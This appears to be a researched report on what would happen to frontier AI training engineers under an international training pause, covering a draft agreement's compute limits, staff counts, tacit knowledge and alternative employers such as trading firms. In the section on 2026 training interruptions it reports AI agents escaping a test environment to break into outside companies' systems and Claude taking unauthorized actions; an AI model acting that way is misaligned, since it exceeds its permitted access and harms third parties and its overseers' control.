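# Where Frontier AI Engineers Would Go During an International Training Pause

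## What would a training pause stop, and whose work would end?

An AI training pause is an agreed halt to training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. Companies may keep using the models they already have to answer questions, an activity called inference. During training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. Proposals for an international pause target the largest training runs, which produce frontier models, the most capable of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China train these models.

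An international training pause would forbid or greatly reduce the work of several thousand people who train frontier models or improve the methods for training them. Where they went would matter for two reasons. Teams that break up lose working skill (know-how decay), so a restart would take longer. But people who leave take their skill with them, and some might take it to states or groups that had lacked it (proliferation). No such pause has ever happened, so the evidence on both effects has to come from draft agreements, the AI labour market, existing law and the history of weapons scientists whose programmes closed.

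### One draft agreement

The text of a pause agreement would determine what it stops, and few people have written one out in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one out article by article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards human extinction as a likely result of building AI that far exceeds people at everything. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a technical body under both countries sets and adjusts the limits. They expect the halt to last as long as the safety problems do, potentially decades, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

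The draft measures training in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic, and sets three thresholds:

- **10^24 operations.** Nobody may train a new model with more than this.
- **10^23 operations.** Nobody may use more than this to train a pre-agreement model further.
- **10^22 operations.** Anyone who wants to exceed this must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and must wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only methods on an approved list.

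Training runs below 10^22 operations face no oversight. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the ceiling of 10^24. The largest cluster the draft allows outside a monitored facility is sixteen Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and around two years to reach 10^24, so cheating with a single hidden cluster of legal size would be very slow.

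The lower cap on further training exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them are free to download and nobody can recall them, but an agreement can still stop people from improving them much.

Much AI work would remain legal. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, on chips that inspectors monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would continue, and the draft expressly encourages it. The technical body could also let a self-driving or medical project exceed the 10^24 ceiling.

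A cap on computation would not stop progress by itself, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under any fixed limit (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much computation today. Progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

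For this reason the draft adds a category of restricted research, meaning research that an agreement forbids or monitors because it would raise AI capabilities or weaken verification. The category has four parts: better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. States would have to prevent the prohibited part of this work and also stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The draft is also meant to cover remote work, such as when a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

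The number of engineers a pause proposal would idle depends more on this research clause than on the thresholds. The clause would end the work of a specialist in training algorithms. Under a cap alone, she would keep her job and probably become more valuable, since efficiency would be the only legal way to get a better general model.

### Breakout time, and why people count towards it

Breakout time is how long a state or group would need to build a prohibited model after deciding to break the agreement. A long breakout time gives other governments a chance to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues discuss it mostly as a matter of hardware. They think a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are useful and because they believe inspectors can tell inference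 from training.

That choice makes people more important. A government that defected under this draft would already have accelerators in its data centres, old models to start from and plenty of data, but it might lack a working team. Somebody has to choose the mix of data, keep thousands of chips running together for weeks and recognise early that a run is going wrong, and documents do not fully convey part of that skill. Finke proposes that a state should give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. Nobody knows whether a scattered team could reassemble that quickly, and if it could not, the breakout time would depend on staff rather than construction.

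If a pause began now but left AI models that can write code running, many people would still have a partial substitute for the idled engineers. Those who wanted to restart training would be hindered less by the decay of know-how, and newcomers would need to recruit less human help. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem able to do much AI research, that once models could automate that research, an agreement would have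 to control inference as well as training.

### Which jobs would go

The draft regulates training runs and research topics but does not list occupations. The following table is therefore an inference from its articles and the usual division of labour in an AI company.

| Work | What would end | What would stay legal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: the first and broadest stage, which gives a model its general abilities | New runs above 10^24 operations; research on better general methods | Smaller runs with approved methods; models for single applications |
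| Reinforcement learning: rewarding a model for successful attempts at tasks | Runs above 10^23 on existing models; new training algorithms | Modest adjustments, under inspection above 10^22 |
| Training infrastructure: making thousands of chips work as one machine | Support for frontier runs; research on training across scattered sites | Operating the same chips for inference |
| Data: collecting, cleaning and generating training material | Supply for frontier runs; new general-purpose techniques | Supply for approved runs and narrow models |
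| Safety | Experiments that need very large runs | Evaluation, monitoring, study of how existing models work inside |
| Inference: serving models to users | Research on algorithms that make models more capable in use | Day-to-day service, with inspectors present |
| Product | Very little directly | Nearly everything, on models that hardly improve |

Pretraining researchers would lose the most, because they specialise in the large training runs the agreement would prevent. Many of them would have little interest in the permitted runs, which would be a fraction of the old scale and limited to a fixed list of methods. Infrastructure engineers would be better placed, because a data centre that serves a model to millions of people also needs someone to keep its chips in use and its network running.

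Much of what safety staff do would be legal and in great demand, since the pause is meant to allow time for it. But techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also tend to make it more useful, so the technical body would have to decide whether such work counts as a general improvement in capability. A safety researcher could therefore move between encouraged and restricted work from month to month.

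Scher and colleagues note in passing that technical experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". They suggest that governments track the employment of people who used to do restricted research and interview them.

### How many people

The same authors wanted to know whether inspectors could keep track of the researchers, so they added up the named contributors to six models. The total was 2,708: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

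This count is rough. It leaves out Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because neither publishes enough detail about its contributors. Google's list alone makes up 42% of the total and is almost six times as long as DeepSeek's, probably because the two companies differ in whom they credit as well as in size. Contributor lists also tend to include people in evaluation, safety or product work whom a pause would barely affect. The lists for Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024, so they omit later hires, and someone who moved from one company to another may be counted twice. With those caveats, four in five of the names come from the three American companies in the count.

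To allow for the missing companies, Scher and colleagues raised the figure to "on the order of 5,000" researchers. They call this estimate conservative, which it is for an inspector, who would rather look for too many people than too few. It is less suited to planning new jobs for idled engineers, because it counts the technical staff of leading companies, some of whom would keep their work. Scher and colleagues also estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research. Attendance at the top AI conferences, which they put at 70,000, gives an idea of the wider pool. The chip clauses extend to the main hardware companies, which employ close to a million people, though Scher and colleagues suspect that only a few thousand of these are crucial researchers.

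Their figure for the core group, the people able to lead a frontier training effort, is much smaller, in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's research laboratory for general AI, who said in a 2025 interview that there were "sub-150" people to whom he would give a very large computing budget for building a frontier model. This is one executive's impression of whom he could trust, which presumably depends on whom he has met or worked with, so it may well undercount engineers in China. It also leaves out people who could learn to lead a large run but have never had the chance. Still, a recruiter for a new programme would be making the same sort of judgement with the same sort of information.

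*Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement from July 2026, offers a loose check on these numbers. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed it are about half as many as the 2,708 people on the six contributor lists. Not all of them train models; one is Anthropic's head of public benefit. But the leading signatories include company or research heads from Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, two start-ups missing from those lists. By 2026, the relevant people therefore worked for more employers than the older count covers. "Several thousand, with a core of a few hundred or fewer" is still a fair working estimate, though there is much less evidence for the size of the core than for the total.

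### Pacing is not a pause

As of December 2026, no training pause is in force anywhere. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no agreement between them limits training. Since the summer, the industry has been debating "pacing", which would affect the people who do the work quite differently than a pause would.

The signatories of the July statement ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to slow down later, and they name no threshold or date. Amodei, who signed it, wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among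 companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He did propose legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

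*AI 2040: Plan A*, a well-known scenario published the same month as the statement, falls between pacing and a halt. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote it as a recommendation to governments. In it, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's term for this, a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries continue to scale up slowly. Some readers objected that the plan does too little to stop researchers from sharing discoveries with each other. One of its authors replied that banning such speech would have drawbacks, including a less informed public debate about AI risk, and added that Plan S, a stricter variant in the same document, "might even be better than Plan A".

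Under Plan A or Amodei's speed limits, most training engineers would keep their jobs but face more checks and delays. Only a halt like the one in the Scher draft would put large numbers of them out of work. The proposals that now have the most support inside the companies would idle the fewest people, so mass job losses among engineers are worth planning for but are not the expected outcome.

### What staff did when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training

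Two companies interrupted part of their training in 2026, for their own reasons. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, as did other research and work on customer products, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), which adds that OpenAI had never before paused development over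 safety. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning with its most advanced systems, now cut off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI said that in the meantime staff hardened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring of models in training. They also reviewed the suspended workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart, and moved safety research to the new, more secure environments first. Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, in a remark that the newsletter thezvi reproduced. He was referring to computing resources, and OpenAI has not disclosed in these accounts which staff did the work, how many engineers changed tasks or whether any left.

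Anthropic gave more detail in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reporting that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after incidents of its own. Before that pause, the company had begun reassigning staff for security reasons. From April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and rotated researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning into safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. In April Anthropic also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, during which the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them.

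So a frontier company can, at short notice, find some of its training staff useful work close to what they already know. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that "neither is stopping", so the two companies' measures are only a limited guide to what would happen in an international pause. These engineers stayed with their employer and could expect to return to training within weeks or months. They could not expect that under a halt that might last decades, and their employer would have less reason to keep paying for skills it could not use.

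## What know-how does an engineer carry to a new employer?

The engineers whom OpenAI and Anthropic moved to other tasks in 2026 stayed at their companies, so their knowledge stayed there too. If a halt lasted many years, a good number would leave. What a new employer gained by hiring one would depend on the kind of knowledge needed to train a frontier model.

Some of this know-how consists of facts an engineer could write on a page, such as the learning rate (how far each step of training moves the model's parameters) that works at a given model size, or a mix of data that the company tried and dropped. Knowing what failed can be worth more than knowing what worked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and badly in large ones. A company can find out which ideas fail only by running expensive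 large experiments, which it can skip if a new hire already knows the results.

Personal skill is harder to hand over. If a model's error, which should fall steadily, jumps three weeks into a training run, the cause may be a batch of corrupted text, a faulty chip or a learning rate set too high. An engineer who has watched many runs can often guess the cause and judge whether to wait or go back to a copy saved the day before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes watching over a large run as particularly tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and quick interventions.

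A team also has skill that no single member holds, so an engineer who leaves alone takes only part of it. The data staff know which sources are suspect, the infrastructure staff know which machines fail under load, and the researchers remember what came before the last crash. When the training error jumps, they can combine what they know within an hour because each of them knows whom to ask and whose warnings to take seriously.

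Facts can get out in an email or a stolen file, without anybody changing jobs. Engineers take their personal skill with them when they leave, but a team's skill moves only if enough colleagues leave together.

### Lasers, sapphire and bombs

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The best-known evidence for it is the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and cheap, and someone who had already built one could assemble the simpler version in a few days. The Canadians published papers, gave talks and received visitors. Yet Collins met nobody who had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had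 tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff. Of the twelve links he mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long period.

Collins later explained one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but those who had only the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to fire. So part of what a visitor learned was a fact that nobody had thought to write down.

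Physicists at Glasgow had a similar experience in the 1990s, when they tried to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) recounts that for about twenty years nobody outside Moscow had come near the Russian figure. The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian then spent a week in Glasgow, but they succeeded only after he returned for another week in 1999. One of the Glasgow group soon repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. They had mainly learned patience from the Russian, who would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a poor reading. He also had shortcuts, such as using a weaker vacuum for trial runs, which halved the waiting time. A few weeks of shared work passed on know-how that two decades of publications had not, at least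 between groups that were already expert.

A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed for reasons they never found. By contrast, a copied training program run on the same kind of chips should mostly do what the original did, because the code already contains many of the details that a laser builder knew only from practice. Tacit knowledge probably matters less for repeating a known training run than for moving to new chips, a larger scale or a new method.

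Nuclear weapons are closer to frontier AI in size and secrecy. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the craft. The book version, MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, sets out three kinds of evidence for this:

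- Building the first bomb turned out much harder than the physics suggested. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.
- American designers told the two sociologists that a recruit with a suitable background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One put the number of good designers in the whole country in the late 1980s at about fifty.
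- Later programmes took longer than the original one, even with help. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and needed four years. Britain had more than twenty veterans of Los Alamos and needed five.

The main objection concerns the last of these. Almost every programme had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, and making the material was usually by far the larger job. Nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken a country that already had the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, and add that urgency and funding affected the dates. They also acknowledge that some of the designers they interviewed were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave those designers a motive to stress that judgment was irreplaceable.

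The objection is a serious problem for any comparison with a training pause. A government that broke an agreement of the kind Scher and colleagues drafted would already have its accelerators. It would therefore resemble a country that already had plutonium, the one case for which there is no historical timing. The Soviet Union, France and China also all built bombs without a designer from an earlier programme. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge brings more early failures, higher costs and delay, but is unlikely to stop a programme. Even the delay shrinks as products replace skills. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, but now they can buy a machine to do it.

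Just knowing that something can be done also helps. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them took less time than the Americans had. Something similar happened in AI with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI previewed its first in September 2024, and DeepSeek, with staff trained mostly in China, released a comparable one four months later.

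### The chemists who left Germany

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) measured how much a whole country gained from people who moved, whereas the laser and bomb cases concern whether a copy worked. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and many chemists went to the United States. The paper compared American inventors' patents from 1920 to 1970 in the émigré chemists' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

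The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists based an estimate on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. The chemists had chosen those fields before anyone knew they would have to leave. The increase remained substantial. The economists also found that it came largely from the émigrés drawing new people into their fields, and much less from their making established American inventors more productive.

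That last finding may matter more for a pause than the 31% does. An engineer who trains newcomers could change what a country can do long after her own knowledge is out of date, and a pause lasting decades would leave time for that. But the chemists joined a rich country with a large chemical industry, and they could work and publish in the open. An expert in a secret programme could not attract recruits in the same way. The study covers chemists because patents capture chemistry well. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists explain that the émigré physicists, some of whom worked on the bomb, produced knowledge that was often classified and rarely patented. The economists therefore could not measure weapons work, which is the part of this migration most like frontier training under a pause.

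### When AI researchers changed employer

Staff moves between AI companies are a loose version of this experiment. The table lists four laboratories founded by people who had left other laboratories, and one hiring campaign.

| Case | Who moved | Money and compute | Time to a competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Seven founders, all from OpenAI, and some colleagues | $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022; chips undisclosed | First Claude trained by summer 2022 and released in March 2023; a model on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2024 |
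| Mistral, April 2023 | Three founders, two from Meta and one from Google DeepMind | €105 million at the start; a rented cluster and time on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy | Five months to a strong small model; eight to one on a par with GPT-3.5, then a year old |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Three founders, one of them OpenAI's former chief scientist; about ten staff by September | $1 billion in 2024, $2 billion more in 2025; Google's TPU chips | No model released by the end of 2025 |
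| Thinking Machines, February 2025 | About 30 people, many from OpenAI | $2 billion in July 2025; chips undisclosed | None of its own by the end of 2025; a service for adjusting other companies' open models that October |
| Meta, summer 2025 | More than 50 researchers by August, by press counts, over 20 of them from OpenAI | More than a million GPUs planned for the year | About nine months, to Muse Spark in April 2026 |

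Mistral was the fastest, at eight months. Two of its founders had come from Meta, where they helped write the paper on LLaMA, Meta's language model. The paper appeared two months before they started the company and described the method in some detail. Skill they gained on that project may have made them quick, but much of the method was public, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to their speed. They were also aiming at a target that OpenAI had passed a year earlier.

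Anthropic took longer and had a more ambitious goal. Its founders included the lead engineer of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and several of the people who had worked out how a model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow. This was the closest the industry has come to an intact team changing employers. They still took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, which kept advancing during that time. The founders also raised the money for chips on the strength of their reputations, so nobody can tell how much of their progress came from skill and how much from compute.

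Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines had well-known people and billions of dollars, but neither released a frontier model in its first year or so. This is weak evidence that they could not have built one, because Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that it would sell nothing before reaching superintelligence, and Thinking Machines chose to start with a tool for other researchers.

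Meta comes closest to a test of what new people alone can do, because it already had an enormous stock of chips and a large staff when its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. It then offered some researchers pay packages reported to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta said that its new model, Muse Spark, matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training computation. Progress across the industry would account for some of that reduction. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a year's delay alone would cut the computation to a third. The rest could have come from the new staff, the new management and data that came with them, or the rebuilding of a system that had worked poorly. After this hiring, Meta was close to the leading companies but, by its own account, still behind in coding.

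Such a list can easily miss start-ups that failed to keep going, like Adept. It was founded in 2022 and led by David Luan, the executive who later counted fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget. Two of its other founders had helped to invent the transformer. The company raised more than $400 million, but in 2024 Luan and much of the team left for Amazon. Adept said its original plan would have required it to spend a lot of attention on raising money for its models. If people this accomplished could not continue without a richer partner, a small state or private group that hired two or three idled engineers would need much more than their knowledge.

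Lawsuits show what employers fear losing. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its model Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from work on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring staff to obtain secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint, with leave to amend it, because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI itself had acquired or used any secrets. The case against Li involves one person and no new model, so it can't be used to measure the value of a transfer of know-how. But xAI could identify files to the court, and it would have had much more trouble describing Li's judgment about a training run that was going wrong.

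Together, the moves suggest that a small group with recent experience of large training runs can get within a year or two of the frontier if it has at least a hundred million dollars and access to chips. None of them shows one engineer doing this alone. All of these people could also hire freely, consult old colleagues and read new papers, which an engineer violating an agreement could not do safely.

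### What automation does to the price of an expert

Most of these moves happened before AI models did much of the research. How much of it the models do now is hard to establish from what staff say. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used a model. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are poorly calibrated when answering such questions.

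Tests of the models themselves give mixed evidence on whether progress is speeding up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2026 that benchmarks run by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August, while Anthropic's own tests showed faster improvement in its newest models. IFP divides AI research into software engineering, where AI has clearly progressed, and research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas that improved the result by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time, even though taste was supposed to be where humans kept their advantage. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast in which AI would do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

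A company has to find, persuade and pay each additional expert engineer, but it needs only chips to run another copy of a model. As models take over more of the work, the supply of that kind of skill depends less on a few thousand people and more on who has the model and how many chips they can spare for it. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this shift through the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on things like computing rather than staff.

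Automation need not make all experts less valuable at the same time. A reader discussing a post by Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gave a simple case. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs its share of that work, then even instant coding can only double the output. Whoever does the other work becomes the bottleneck, and more valuable for a while. On this reasoning, automation would first reduce the value of the engineers who write and repair training code, and only later that of the core group who decide what to train. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his own modelling.

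Compute matters for research as well as for the final training run. Scher reports an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The draft agreement would let anyone own sixteen without monitoring. So an idled engineer with a private cluster and a capable model could illegally continue much early-stage research, but would need far more chips to find out which ideas still work at full scale.

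Automation could also weaken the skills engineers bring to a new employer. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who hand the practical work to AI may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot its errors. Engineers could therefore start losing know-how before any pause began, and someone who left a frontier company in 2027 might have directed many runs but repaired few by hand.

All of this assumes that the new employer can use a strong model. Scher's list of ways to enforce a research ban includes monitoring what people ask AI models to do and allowing chips to run only approved models. If inspectors could make such controls work, a government that wanted to train in secret would lose its automated help and have to go back to recruiting people, unless it had stolen a model or downloaded a good enough open one.

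## Which industries could employ idled training engineers?

An engineer put out of work by a pause would probably look first for a legal job that used the same skills. The most likely employers outside the frontier companies own or rent thousands of accelerators. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires any cluster larger than sixteen H100s to be in a monitored facility, so inspectors would monitor the chips at nearly all of these employers too.

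### Trading firms

Algorithmic trading firms use computers to forecast prices and trade on the forecasts. Several now use large neural networks. The American firm Jane Street's job advertisement *Machine Learning Researcher* offers work on the deep learning models behind the firm's trading, with "tens of thousands of high-end GPUs". Its *A look inside our newest data center* describes a single Texas site with 4,032 GPUs, about 250 times what the draft would allow without monitoring. XTX Markets, a British competitor, reports more than 25,000 GPUs and only 300 employees. It is building a campus in Finland that could draw 250 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics. In August, the cloud company CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) announced a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar deal to rent computing to a third firm, Hudson River Trading.

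A pretraining researcher would recognise much of the work at trading firms. Hudson River Trading's *AI Researcher* (2026) advertises a job on "foundation models for markets", which learn from vast amounts of market data to predict what the market will do next. The researcher would prepare data, design the network and study how it behaves in training. Applicants need two years of deep learning research in any field. Experience with language models is welcome but not required. Infrastructure engineers would have even less to learn. In *Machine Learning Performance Engineer*, Jane Street seeks people who can link GPUs into clusters and understand the algorithms that let many chips train one model together.

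Other skills would transfer less well to trading. Markets change as competitors adapt, so a pattern a model has learned can disappear, and knowing which web pages make good training text would not help a trader.

Jane Street pays machine learning staff a base salary of $300,000, plus a bonus. Hudson River Trading offers $200,000 to $300,000 plus a bonus, and the total may be around $500,000 even for juniors, judging by the title of eFinancialCareers' *Pleasant trading firm paying juniors $500k not immune to AI firms poaching*. That is far less than the packages Meta reportedly offered a few researchers in 2025, but a pause would end the race that produced those offers. Jane Street could afford to hire more people. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), it made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025 with 3,500 employees, which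 is more than $11 million per employee.

People already move between trading and AI, recently mostly towards AI. eFinancialCareers reports that several Hudson River Trading developers left for AI start-ups within a year and that at least two went to OpenAI. Some trading firms are competing for the same people. eFinancialCareers' *Electronic trading giant Optiver is building out a new AI Lab* describes a new laboratory in Shanghai, so this demand extends beyond New York and London.

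Jobs at trading firms would slow the loss of know-how, because the engineers would keep training large models. But they would also make inspectors' work harder. Jane Street tells applicants that the peculiarities of trading force it to search for novel techniques, and a technique that helps a market model learn faster might do the same for a language model. Someone would have to decide whether developing such techniques counts as restricted research, at firms that profit from keeping their methods secret.

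### Advertising, cars, medicines, weather and the cloud

Advertising and recommendation systems predict which advertisement or video a person will click on. They need enormous amounts of fresh data and large clusters, so data and infrastructure staff would suit the work. Google and Meta own the biggest such businesses and also train frontier models, so many of their engineers could move into this work without leaving the company.

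Self-driving and robotics companies train models on video and sensor data and use reinforcement learning in simulation. Tesla said in mid-2025 that its main training cluster in Texas was equivalent to 67,000 H100s. Self-driving projects could also qualify for an exemption from the 10^24 ceiling, which gives them a legal advantage over trading.

Drug companies use similar networks to predict the shapes of proteins and propose new molecules, but they have far fewer chips. Eli Lilly announced a cluster of just over 1,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips in 2025. Weather models need even fewer. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a forecasting model published in 2023, on 32 of Google's TPU chips in about four weeks. A researcher who likes designing models could do good work in these fields, but someone who specialises in keeping 50,000 chips running would have little to do. Public institutes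 also pay much less than trading firms.

Cloud companies, which rent out chips and serve existing models, would mostly want infrastructure engineers and have few openings for people who design training runs.

| Employer | Fleet | Work | Known pay | Best-matching skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Tens of thousands of GPUs | Deep learning for trading | $300,000 base, plus bonus | Pretraining, infrastructure |
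| Hudson River Trading | Multi-billion-dollar rental; number of chips undisclosed | Foundation models for markets | $200,000–300,000 base, plus bonus | Pretraining, data, GPU programming |
| XTX Markets | More than 25,000 GPUs | Forecasts for over 53,000 financial instruments | – | Pretraining, data |
| Advertising: Meta | More than a million GPUs planned for 2025, shared with its language models | Ranking advertisements and posts | – | Data, infrastructure |
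| Self-driving and robotics: Tesla | 67,000 H100 equivalents in mid-2025 | Models that drive cars and control robots | – | Reinforcement learning, data, infrastructure |
| Drug discovery: Eli Lilly | Just over 1,000 GPUs, announced in 2025 | Models of proteins and molecules | – | Model design |
| Scientific computing: JUPITER, a German public supercomputer | About 24,000 Nvidia chips | Climate, physics and AI research | – | Infrastructure, model design |
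| Cloud: CoreWeave | More than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 | Renting out chips, serving models | – | Infrastructure, inference |

The fleets are not strictly comparable because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Fleet size is also a poor guide to the number of jobs. XTX has more than 80 GPUs for every employee, and Hudson River Trading advertises its "very high GPU-to-researcher ratios."

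### How many could they take?

A rough first-year estimate starts from the figure of 5,000 researchers that Scher and colleagues use and relies on assumed hiring rates.

- **Idled staff.** If a third of the 5,000 kept their work in evaluation, safety or serving models, about 3,300 would need something else to do.
- **Moves within a company.** Google, Meta and Alibaba, which all have large businesses besides frontier AI, account for 69% of the names on the six contributor lists. Those lists leave out Anthropic and xAI, so half is a safer share. If half of those 1,650 people found other work inside their company, that would place about 800.
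- **Trading.** Jane Street and XTX together employ 3,800 people. If they increased their staff by a twentieth, they would take 190. Allowing slightly more for the rest of the industry gives about 400.
- **Everyone else.** Cars, robots, medicines, science and the cloud might take 500 between them.

That makes 1,700, or about half of the idled engineers. The result depends most on how many idled staff the large companies move internally. The total would be about 1,300 if a quarter of them moved and about 2,100 if three quarters did. The estimate also assumes that people can take jobs wherever they arise, but one in five people on the lists comes from a Chinese company and might have trouble getting a visa for New York.

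The core group would be much easier to place because it is small enough that trading firms alone could hire everyone in it. Most of the others could presumably find ordinary programming jobs, which would provide an income but do little to preserve their skill at training large models.

### If investment fell at the same time

These figures assume that employers would keep hiring as usual, but a pause might prevent that. Investors have paid for many data centres expecting ever larger models, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. If AI shares collapsed, companies could freeze hiring just as thousands of engineers started applying.

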